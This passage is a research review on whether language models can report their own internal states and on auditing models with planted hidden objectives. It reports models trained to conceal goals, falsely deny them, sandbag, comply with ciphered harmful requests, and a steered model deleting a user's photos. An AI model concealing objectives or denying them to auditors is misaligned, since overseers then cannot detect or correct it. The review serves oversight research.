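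A model's failure to report an injected state may not carry over to natural states either. When a state regularly affects a model's answers, training can link it to the words that express it. An arbitrary vector added at an arbitrary layer may miss those links.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary use because the question isn't about injection. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model tended to say it was intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer must depend on the earlier activations. The model may be checking what it had intended to say, but the vector could also have made bread seem like an established topic of the conversation.

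*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied states that arose without any injection. Eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 ten-turn conversations. At every turn, the researchers used linear probes to measure how happy, interested, focused and impulsive the model appeared from its activations, and asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9. They left the questions and ratings out of the rest of the conversation.

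The ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings from before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive relationship, those readings explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while readings taken as the model began its answer explained 13.6%. The question had changed the state by a median of about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the model's last response changed it just as much.

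When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction while asking the question, the rating usually moved the expected way, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average depending on the state. The models could therefore use this information if it was present as they answered. An injection that continues during the question ensures that it is present, but a state from earlier in a conversation may have faded by then. The probes may not capture exactly what the ratings are about, and a rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 cases.

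If a model's answer disagrees with a decoder's description of activations from before the question, each may be right about the state it had access to.

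## Does training a model to report open an existing route or build a new one?

Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about its own states. If it then answers correctly, the training may have opened an existing route, for example by removing a tendency to answer "nothing unusual", or it may have built a new one. The score on the trained task doesn't show which happened. As with decoders, testing whether the ability transfers to states absent from the training is more informative.

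### A pain state that models don't mention

Ferrara's experiments compare untrained models, probes and trained models on the same injected pain state. The state is a direction, found in several open models by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Injecting it changes what a model does. In one test, Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain direction, in 29% with a sadness direction of the same length, and never without an injection.

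The injection lasted while the model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. When Ferrara then asked what had changed, the model could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. There were 120 tasks, three wordings of the question and four injection strengths, from 0.3 to 1.5 times the typical length of an activation. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, plus versions of the two Qwen models with an adapter that removes their trained denial of having feelings. Ferrara compared the answers with three controls:

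- sham runs without an injection, which reveal false alarms;
- random directions that disturb the model's next-word predictions as much as the pain direction does, to within 3%, which show whether the model notices only the disruption;
- a text-only condition without the vector, which shows how much the model's altered answer gives away.

In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the smaller models never named the pain. In the remaining one, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials. The trained denial of feelings doesn't explain this. With the adapter that removes that denial, the smaller Qwen model reported a pattern with no emotional character in at least 90% of trials under one wording, with or without an injection.

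In these tests the injection stopped before the question. When Ferrara continued it through the question and the answer, at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models still named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At the highest strength Llama named it in 37.8%, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that Ferrara presented as someone else's writing, so the injection apparently affected whatever the model wrote. But in 6 of 20 comparisons involving sadness and fear, the models named the injected emotion more often when asked about themselves than when judging the passage.

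The information was available where the models formed their answers. A linear probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. A probe using only the text reached 58% to 77% in the smaller models.

Ferrara then trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 80 tasks to report the injected state, keeping the text the same whatever the injection. On 40 new tasks, the trained models named the state correctly every time. Without the adapter, the same models never named an emotion on the same transcripts.

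This perfect score is weak evidence of an existing route. In a second experiment, the models were also trained to label a random direction "something unusual not listed here". They learned to report it as reliably as pain, although a random vector has no natural description. If training can attach a label to an arbitrary vector, it could have done the same for pain without an existing route.

The second experiment also tested transfer. Ferrara trained the adapter on pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and the random direction, then tested it on five directions it had never seen. It still got every trained direction right on new tasks, but only 0% to 6% of the new ones in Qwen2.5-7B and none in Llama. The wrong answers show a pattern:

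| New direction | Qwen2.5-7B's usual answer | Llama-3.1-8B's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Pain | Pain |
| Anger | Fear | Fear or nothing |
| Calm | Nothing | Nothing |
| Music | Joy | Nothing |
| Second random direction | Nothing | Nothing |

Pain is the trained direction closest to sadness, and fear is the closest to anger. The adapter seems to have learned regions around the trained vectors, each with its own label. A model that had gained general access to its states should have reported sadness correctly, since the word was in its vocabulary and on the list of options. Ferrara concludes that training opens a narrow route, and that the results don't point to a general channel that the untrained models leave unused.

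### Many tasks but only six states

The training set contains only six injected states, which is too few to settle this question. Its 80 tasks vary the text around those states, so they can train the adapter to ignore the text. But the adapter can easily get all six states right by memorizing their vectors, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn anything more general.

Training may even have discouraged the right answers, because "sadness" and "anger" were always among the options but never correct, so the model could learn to avoid them. Ferrara acknowledges that the experiment can't tell whether the model learned to map particular vectors to labels or has a general classifier that training restricted to the trained labels. The second possibility fits what happened when Ferrara asked "which option best describes you right now?", a wording absent from training. Qwen then named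 anger correctly in 51% of trials and sadness in 17.5%, though Llama still named none of the new states.

The second random direction is better evidence for Ferrara's conclusion. It had the same correct label as the first, and training had rewarded that label, but both models answered that nothing had changed. They had apparently learned to recognize one random vector rather than unusual activity in general, although a single example gave them little chance to learn the broader rule.

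Ferrara also split the directions into trained and new ones only once per model, and the two models answered in different formats. The adapter changes the attention layers, so it could have created the reporting computation itself. A stronger test would train on hundreds of states and hold out entire categories of states.

### Training on hundreds of learned behaviors

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a test on that scale for learned behaviors, the lasting tendencies a model acquires in fine-tuning. An injected state, by contrast, is present only for a particular exchange. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some mention tidal pools in any context, some introduce errors when asked to fix spelling, and some play harmful roles such as downplaying fire risks. Because the researchers knew what they had taught each model, they could write a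 correct first-person description of that behavior.

They then trained one LoRA adapter across many of these models to give the matching description when asked a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. A second training stage rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. Most of the main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and six of the eight categories.

The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had trained to have concerning behaviors and not to confess them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best of the methods that use the model's internals, which included activation oracles. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

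The adapter also worked on nine models that answer harmful requests when both the request and the answer are in a cipher. With five guesses allowed per model, a summary of the adapter's reports identified the hidden behavior 57.8% of the time. The reports described the loss of refusals but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, so the models had never learned to produce it as part of their own behavior.

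This is much broader transfer than Ferrara found, but the reports are often wrong. On models without the trained behaviors, the adapter tends to falsely report behaviors from its training set. On two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of its reports described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models without this behavior. But the reports usually described the model as needing a password to answer correctly, a detail from the adapter's training data.

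Another test examined whether training teaches only the labels it rewards. Shenoy and colleagues started from a model that already had one of two AuditBench behaviors, taught further behaviors to copies of it, and trained the adapter to report only those. The original behavior was present throughout training but was never the right answer. The adapter still reported it in 8% of answers for one behavior and 10% for the other, whereas the models never reported it without the adapter. When the researchers instead added the same two behaviors after training the adapter, it reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. The presence of an unrewarded behavior during training therefore made it harder to report, but not impossible.

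Even a correct report may require little self-knowledge. A model that tends to mention tidal pools anywhere may also mention them when it completes a sentence about its own habits. The adapter would then only have to start a suitable sentence, and the learned tendency would add the tidal pools. This counts as an existing route because the behavior causes the words, but it resembles the case where an injected vector for "bread" makes the model say "bread".

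### How little training is enough

If a route already exists, a little training should be enough to open it. Shenoy and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B by shrinking the adapter. A rank-1 LoRA in a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of the full rank-16 LoRA, which covers every layer. Adding one fixed vector at layer 20 raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the untrained model's rate.

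Like the bias in Pepper and colleagues' adapter, this vector is the same for every input. The information about a particular model's behavior must therefore come from the fine-tuned model, as do most of the words. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter elicits a latent ability. They also found signs of the behaviors with the logit lens, without using an adapter. Their conclusion fits the small adapters well but explains less of the full adapter's performance. The untrained rate was low, so even 2.38 times that rate leaves most behaviors unreported.

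The amount of data matters less than its variety. Cutting the training samples from 100 to 12 lowered the rate of correct reports by only 6%. Llama performed just as well on AuditBench when trained on only 40% of the behaviors in each category. If it were learning behaviors one by one, it should have done worse without the other 60%. Going from one category to seven, however, raised Qwen3-14B's rate of correct reports on new behaviors of familiar kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the same model improved only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories, and then stopped improving.

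Larger models benefited more from an adapter. With an adapter, the share of correct reports on new behaviors of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion, while models without one stayed below 10% at every size. Larger models may represent their behavior more clearly, which would give the adapter more existing information to draw on. But they are also better at learning almost anything from examples, so the trend is equally compatible with the adapter building a new route.

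### When the reports stop transferring

Introspection adapters can fail on behaviors very similar to ones they report perfectly. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the released adapter for Qwen3-14B on seven hidden behaviors and on a model with no hidden behavior. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers was right. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, and on none for a model that switches entirely to French. The phrase-inserting behavior may have been in the adapter's training set.

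Changing how a model learns the same behavior can also make the adapter fail. When Kutsyk and Zieliński taught the French phrases again with a larger LoRA that skipped the last ten layers, the adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. Including those layers didn't help. An adapter with general access to what a model has learned should be less sensitive to fine-tuning settings. The result suggests that this adapter works partly by detecting the kind of change that a familiar type of fine-tuning produces.

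Their own method trains a new adapter for each model and never gives it a correct description. It requires the model's fine-tuning data, which introspection adapters don't need. The researchers run the fine-tuned model on prompts from this data and on ordinary prompts, and subtract the average activations:

v = average of h on fine-tuning prompts − average of h on ordinary prompts

They then train the adapter on 37 general questions about the model, each with the beginning of an answer. None of these mentions the hidden behavior. One part of the loss pushes the activations during the answer towards v until their cosine similarity reaches 0.2:

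L_align = average of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

Another part trains the model to continue the answer in the usual way, and a third trains it to describe the behavior instead of performing it. Without the usual text loss, the model trained to switch to French did so in 498 of 500 answers and never described the behavior.

The method succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. It invented behaviors in 29% of answers, compared with 59% for the adapter. Like the introspection adapter, it often named the right behavior but made up the condition that triggers it.

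With this method, training builds a new connection from the question to v but uses an existing ability to describe v. No training example contains the right description, so the model must already be able to turn v into words, as in untrained decoding. But the model doesn't activate v when asked about itself, so the adapter has to learn to do that. The adapter must also do more than add v, because injecting v directly, with the best settings found, gave a correct report in clear English on only 8% of questions, compared with 89% for the trained adapter.

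Kutsyk and Zieliński checked that the reports depend on this particular direction by applying the same random rotation to v at every layer. This preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but destroys their meaning. An adapter trained on the rotated vectors produced no correct reports in 500 answers, whereas one trained on the original vectors got 16.6% right at the same point in training.

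The direction might still reflect the fine-tuning data more than what the model had learned from it. To test this, the researchers trained adapters for five stages in the training of the model that switches to French. At the first two stages, the model had barely learned to switch, and the adapters succeeded on at most 8% of questions. Once it reliably switched, they succeeded on more than 50%. The prompts were in English and were the same at every stage, so only the model's learning could have made French part of v. This is good evidence that the reports depend on the learned behavior, though the test covered only one behavior.

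### Changes that nobody planned

In all these tests, researchers chose a behavior and taught it to a model, but fine-tuning can also change a model's safety by accident. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B that others had made for their own purposes. They measured how each version's answers to 1,523 harmful requests differed from the original model's, then trained adapters to report the change.

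The requests fell into 13 categories. The adapters trained on nine of them and had to state whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, and by how much. The table gives the average of several accuracy measures, out of 100:

| Method | New models | New categories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Always giving the commonest training answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
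| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Adapter that also receives the fine-tuning change | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

When both the model and the category were new, the ordinary adapter barely beat a method that always gives the same answer. The last version did better because it receives two separate inputs at each layer, the output of the original weights and the change that fine-tuning added. The model doesn't have this source of information about itself in ordinary use, so training must have built any route that starts there. For new categories, a probe was better than either adapter. The adapters can also describe in detail what changed, and their descriptions were much better than the untrained models' in every test. For a simple label, though, the adapters showed no clear advantage over an outside classifier.

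Yoshida and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce the reports. They paired models that had correctly reported becoming safer with models that had correctly reported becoming riskier, and began each model's answer with "I became slightly". They then patched activations from one model in each pair into the other to see which ones pushed the next word towards "safer" or "riskier". The largest effects came from the late MLP blocks, and mostly from the original weights rather than the adapter.

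That doesn't show that the path existed before training. The original weights were processing activations that the adapter had already changed in earlier layers, and late layers matter for almost any choice of the next word. To show that training opened an existing path, the researchers would have to find the same path in a model without the adapter.

### An observer with the model's own weights

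*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compares a trained reporter with an activation oracle on the same questions. The researchers trained the observer role of Qwen3.6-27B with a rank-32 LoRA on 49,900 examples. Half were questions about replies that the assistant hadn't written yet. In the other half, the observer had to identify a trait that a hidden instruction had given the assistant, such as talking like a pirate.

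The tests were about other things, such as whether the assistant had changed its opinion to please the user, lied under pressure, or pretended to have run some code. As in the test with the § symbol, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
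| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two other models with the observer's training | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The oracle hardly did better than asking the assistant. But in a separate test, each method had to predict features of a reply from the user's message alone, and the oracle was right 71% of the time, the observer 63% and the untrained assistant 58%. The oracle had also been trained to predict behavior, so this doesn't show that activations are generally the better source for such questions.

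The untrained assistant already scored well above chance, so training didn't have to build everything. Training rewarded only answers in the observer role, but it also raised the assistant's score when the researchers questioned it directly, from 0.776 to 0.892. The assistant's replies had changed too, which may have made them easier to judge. But clearer replies probably explain a small part of the gain, because the score of the other model reading the transcripts rose only from 0.828 to 0.848.

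The observer's score rose steadily with the number of training examples, which fits the idea that training builds a new route at least as well as the idea that it opens an existing one. The observer's large advantage over the two other models suggests that access to the assistant's own weights helps. However, those models did worse than the untrained assistant, so the training may have suited them badly. An observer with the assistant's weights also has the same tendencies, so it can predict what the assistant would do without reading any particular state. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the observer describes internal states that don't show in the model's output, and they suggest testing this by manipulating those states directly.

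### States that no text could have taught the model to name

In some cases, training must have built at least part of the route. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report technical facts about their own processing. The main example uses mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer is an arbitrarily assigned number, so ordinary text could not have taught the model to connect an expert's activity with its number.

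The right answer changes as training changes the model, so Geiping took each label from the same forward pass that the training step used. The training also gave less weight to answers the model could get from a simple table of tokens and their usual experts.

The main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, learned to report its experts, its likely next tokens, and what the logit lens would show at a given layer. It could do this in longer conversations than it had trained on, and for tokens in its own earlier reports. It didn't learn to estimate how much of the routing weight went to the leading expert. Models from three other families also learned to report their routing, with varying success.

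This has the same effect as a shuffled-label control, where researchers pair states with arbitrary names to test whether a model can learn the pairings. Because a model can learn them, accurate reports after enough training don't show that it already had a route for reporting those states.

The trained model may not read the routing decision itself, and could instead learn to repeat the router's calculation from the same context. Geiping tested this with near ties, where tiny rounding differences decide which of two experts ranks first. The model usually named one of the two, but it picked the top-ranked one only at chance. When Geiping changed the routing by hand, the reports stayed well above chance for most kinds of change, but not when a random expert replaced the top one. The reports therefore depend partly on what happens inside the model, but the model doesn't simply read out the router's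 choice.

### Which tests separate the two

Several of these studies ran tests that bear on whether training opened a route or built one:

| Test | If training opens a route | If training builds a route | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of state or behavior | Reports transfer widely | Reports stay close to the trained cases | Ferrara; Shenoy and colleagues; Yoshida and colleagues; *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* |
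| Amount of data | Accuracy levels off early | Accuracy keeps rising with more examples | Shenoy and colleagues; *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* |
| Adapter size | A very small adapter does most of the work | Small adapters fail | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Model scale | Larger models need less training | Larger models may also learn faster, so the test is weak | Shenoy and colleagues, without measuring how much training each size needs |
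| Arbitrary labels or random directions | Real states are easier to learn | Arbitrary ones are just as easy | Ferrara and Geiping trained on them; Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced the real direction with a random one |
| Causal checks | The path also works without the adapter | The path depends on the adapter | Yoshida and colleagues patched trained models; Geiping changed the routing; Ferrara added directions in untrained models |

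In a causal check, Ferrara added the pain direction at the token where the untrained model forms its answer, at seven different depths. The model chose pain in at most 5 of 60 trials. But a single added vector doesn't reproduce everything that an injection during the whole task leaves at that position. Ferrara therefore proposes measuring the full difference the injection makes there, patching it into a run without an injection, and doing the same with a trained reporter. If only the trained reporter named the state, the missing part of the route would have to come after that point. If neither did, the reporter would need information from earlier positions, where the search would have to start.

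## If a decoder finds an objective, could the model have stated it?

An objective is harder to identify than a habit such as switching to French, because it is supposed to explain why a model has its habits, and one objective can produce very different ones. A model whose objective is to get high ratings from whatever grades its answers might add chocolate to a recipe and break a convention in code. Even if a decoder identifies such an objective, it takes several assumptions to conclude that the model knew the objective and could have stated it. Audits of models with planted objectives support some of these assumptions much better than others.

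### What decoders have found in models with planted objectives

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, producing six models to audit. Half of the training data was ordinary chat, so the models mostly behaved well on other subjects. The researchers gave each model and its original the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. They gave an activation oracle the differences for the first ten tokens and prompted it to describe "what is happening in this text". An AI agent read ten of these descriptions, questioned both models, and wrote a hypothesis about what the fine-tuning had taught.

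A grader scored the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, and the average was 2. A conclusion gets a 2 if it names the rough subject of the training, such as medicine or business, without indicating that the advice was bad. A 3 requires at least a hint that something is wrong, and a 5 requires a clear statement that the training was unsafe and may have misaligned the model. An agent that used Patchscopes and injected difference vectors instead of the oracle also averaged 2, and one that could only talk to the models scored slightly lower.

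Karvonen and colleagues doubt that higher scores were attainable, because only one of the six models often gave misaligned answers to general questions (18% of the time). That may explain why the agent didn't reach 5, but not why it so rarely reached 3, since all six models had learned to give bad advice in their own subject. In this audit, the oracle helped to find what the training was about, but it didn't find an objective.

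Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model with a more elaborate objective, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study lists 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

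The auditor, another Claude model, could question this version of Haiku and read an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations. To win, the auditor had to show that Haiku knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list its odd habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for looking inside the model. In a typical win, the auditor got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

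The autoencoder clearly helped, but auditors still failed in more than five out of six attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which probably favoured the autoencoder. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. When auditors could search the documents from Haiku's first training stage, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

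The choice of layer mattered too. The output of an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. The output of one for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who used only that layer would have seen the biases without the objective behind them.

### From a described objective to a reportable one

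The inference from "a decoder found it" to "the model could have stated it" can be written out as follows:

1. The decoder took its description of the objective from the model's activations.
2. The state it describes is the objective, and not something that merely accompanies it.
3. When someone asks about the model's goals, this state reaches the answer in a form that the model can put into words.
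4. The model represents the objective as its own.
5. Therefore, the model could have stated its objective if someone had asked in the right way.

**The description may come from the decoder.** In the Haiku audit, the decoder started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it too had learned about the invented study. Its later training text contained none of the documents, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that this training brought out the model's latent knowledge. But the activation may have encoded little more than chocolate and a recipe, and the decoder may have added the study. It would help to run the same decoder on activations from an ordinary Haiku model writing a chocolate recipe. If the decoder still mentioned reward models, the misaligned model must have learned about the study, since the decoder's weights came from it, but we would have no evidence that the model was using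 this knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

Decoders sometimes repeat the wording of the auditor's question, so an objective mentioned in the question can also appear in the answer even if the model doesn't have it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that auditors looking for a hidden objective don't know it in advance and have no examples of it, so these errors are hard to recognize.

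**The state may only be a correlate.** Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, divide a decoder's description into a part that identifies a state and a part that describes what the state does. In their example, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation, whether or not the model is deciding anything. Similarly, if a state is active whenever a recipe resembles one in the Oxford study, a decoder could describe it as being about pleasing reward models even if it plays no role in choosing the ingredients.

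Changing the model's internal state is a better test. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The feature therefore had the effect on the answer that the explanation had described.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar with a simple goal. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user then asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, while the autoencoder's descriptions portrayed the model as knowing that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into vectors, and added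 the difference between them to the model's activations at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and adding a random vector had a smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the state affects the choice, but small changes to the prompt alter the behaviour, and it doesn't seem to appear in the public version of Opus. Šekrst and Geld also propose a weaker interpretation, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that penalizes even numbers. The state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs, since all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

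The state may influence the model's behaviour without influencing its explanation of that behaviour. A state only has to make one token more likely for Opus to choose 42 over 43. Explaining the choice requires the state to make words such as "reward" more likely, which may take different computation in later layers. The experiment doesn't show that Opus lacks this computation, because the user asked only for a number.

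A state can also be active only when it is needed, so an objective that affects recipes might leave no trace in the activations when someone asks the model about its goals. In the Haiku audit, however, the autoencoder sometimes mentioned reward models at the token just before the reply, even for general prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" Something related to the objective may therefore have been present when the model began its answer.

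Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model may have learned to misbehave in response to a trigger that it can't name but other tools can detect. A decoder made from the same model might fail to name the trigger too, so this possibility matters most for objectives that decoders don't find.

**The model may not represent the objective as its own.** Haiku learned from documents that reward models favor chocolate, and it learned from further training to put chocolate in recipes. To report its objective, it also has to represent that it adds chocolate because reward models favor it. A description that mentions "known reward model biases" next to a recipe suggests that Haiku has made this connection, but the decoder might have made it instead.

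A model's denial can be false without the model representing it as false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found that activations can often distinguish a false denial of a hidden goal from the same denial by a model without that goal. For one model, this worked well only after an example of the hidden behaviour had appeared in the conversation. Another model pursued its goal only with certain users, and seemed to treat its denial as true when it talked to the others.

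### What counts as stating an objective

Whether the model could have stated its objective also depends on what counts as stating it. Comsa and Shanahan's definition of introspection requires only that an internal state cause an accurate report of that state.

Comsa and Shanahan discuss two examples. In one, Google's Gemini writes a poem about elephants and describes its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't do that, and the whole account most plausibly imitates how human writers talk about their work. In the other, Gemini has to say whether its sampling temperature is high or low. It describes its recent answers as consistent and not very creative, and correctly concludes that the temperature is low. At a high temperature, it got the answer wrong. Comsa and Shanahan accept the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection because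 the temperature influenced it through the text Gemini had produced.

Under this definition, the misaligned Haiku model could report its objective by rereading its own recipes, noticing the chocolate and remembering the study. A user with the same recipes and documents could reach the same conclusion. Comsa and Shanahan accept this inference because their definition follows philosophical theories on which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. Lindsey would not accept it, because the objective influences the report only through text the model has already written.

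An accurate report can also have the wrong cause. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it has learned to say so. Similarly, a model might say that it exploits reward models because it has read that language models do this. The statement would be true, but the model would be just as likely to make it if it had no such objective.

An auditor may not care how a model arrives at a correct answer. But an answer the model inferred from its own recipes doesn't show whether the model had access to the state the decoder read.

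### Knowledge that a model has but can't produce

The inference also assumes that a model can report information it has stored when asked for it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested this using a distinction from memory research. Information is available if a person has stored it, and accessible if they can retrieve it on demand. A word on the tip of the tongue is available but not accessible.

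Six open models each had 21 attempts to produce each of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words from its definition. The models failed all 21 attempts for 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, but could still pick out most of these words from four options. Among the clear cases, words they recognized outnumbered those they didn't by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

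A model can pass such a test by choosing the option that best fits the definition, so the researchers also gave the models the first letter of the English word or the first character of the Chinese one:

| New attempt after 21 failures | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

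For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". It answered correctly 20 times out of 20 when given the first letter, "u".

A model's repeated failure to state something is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information. However, Xia and colleagues can't tell whether the hint helps a model retrieve the word or only narrows its search for words that fit the definition. The effect may also be specific to words. The same kind of hint worked in 63% of cases for English words, but in only 2.0% for 300 facts of other kinds. A hint about an objective would be even harder to interpret, because a model could easily make up a plausible goal that fits it.

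The models also couldn't tell the two kinds of failure apart. After a wrong answer, they could report that the word was on the tip of their tongue or that they didn't know it. The odds of a tip-of-the-tongue report were almost the same for words they recognized and words they didn't (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.50). If this carries over to objectives, asking a model whether it has a goal it can't put into words won't help much, but letting it reason before it answers might. Step-by-step reasoning recovered English words 31.1 percentage points more often than another plain attempt, and Chinese words only 5.8 points more often.

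### A decoder names a goal and the model denies it

Suppose a travel assistant recommends one hotel chain, Northwind, more often than its prices and reviews justify. A user asks for a hotel in Lisbon, and a decoder describes the model's activations as "steering the user towards Northwind". When someone asks the model whether it favours any hotel chain, its answer is no.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats a person's report about their own mind as a text to be interpreted. The report is evidence of what the person believes about their mental states, but other methods are needed to show whether those beliefs are true. Šekrst and Geld apply this approach to autoencoders, treating their descriptions as evidence of how the decoder describes an activation. They add that a report is evidence about a state only if the state causes the report and the report is about that state. Training an autoencoder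 ensures the first condition but not the second.

The travel assistant's denial also needs interpreting. Its developers may have trained it to answer "no" to all such questions, in which case it would say "no" whether or not it had the preference. The denial then doesn't refute the decoder's description, and the description doesn't show that the model is lying.

Before comparing the two, a researcher should check the decoder. If it also mentions Northwind when given activations from the original model, the mention probably isn't based on the activations. The researcher can then edit the description, for example by changing "towards" to "away from", turn it back into a vector and see whether the recommendations change. Replacing "Northwind" with another chain's name would be a poor edit, because the new vector could simply make that name more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge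 this problem in an experiment where they made Opus end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit".

If the decoder passes these checks, the model may be unable to state the preference, or training may have taught it to conceal a preference that it could otherwise state. Concealment in this sense doesn't require any intention to deceive. Several further observations could help to distinguish the two:

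| Observation | If the model is unable to say it | If training taught it to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes the start of the reply, "The chain I favour is" | It names Northwind no more often than in a sentence about another assistant | It names Northwind mainly in the sentence about itself |
| Someone asks about similar habits that nobody trained it to hide | It gets these wrong too | It describes them correctly |
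| Someone asks a version saved before any training to deny the preference | That version also fails | That version names Northwind |
| Researchers weaken its tendency to refuse or deny | It still fails, or claims preferences at random | It names Northwind and few false preferences |

The saved version is probably the best evidence because it shows what the model could say before it learned to deny its objective. The completed reply needs the comparison with another assistant because a model that favours Northwind may mention it in any sentence about hotels.

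Training the model to admit its preference would be less informative. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), such training made GPT-4.1 admit hidden objectives more often without significantly changing how often it achieved them, but the training could have created the mechanism behind the new admissions.

Checking the activations for the preference while the model denies having it doesn't show whether the model is concealing the preference or can't state it, either. A model that can't put the preference into words might still represent it, and a model that conceals the preference might deny it without retrieving it, as a secret-word model can.

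Repeated denials also leave some room for doubt. If a model would name Northwind with probability p each time it is asked, the chance of 20 denials in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.14, so 20 denials are still compatible with a model that would admit the preference about one time in seven. If every way of asking fails, there may no longer be a difference between a model that won't state the preference and one that can't, because training a model to deny something could eventually destroy its ability to say it. Only the saved version could then show that the model once had the ability.

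The model might also be able to report part of the truth. It could learn from its own answers that it often recommends Northwind but have no access to the reason. Those recommendations are independent evidence of the preference. But if a model had an objective that hadn't yet affected its behaviour, there would be little independent evidence for checking the decoder's description or the model's denial.
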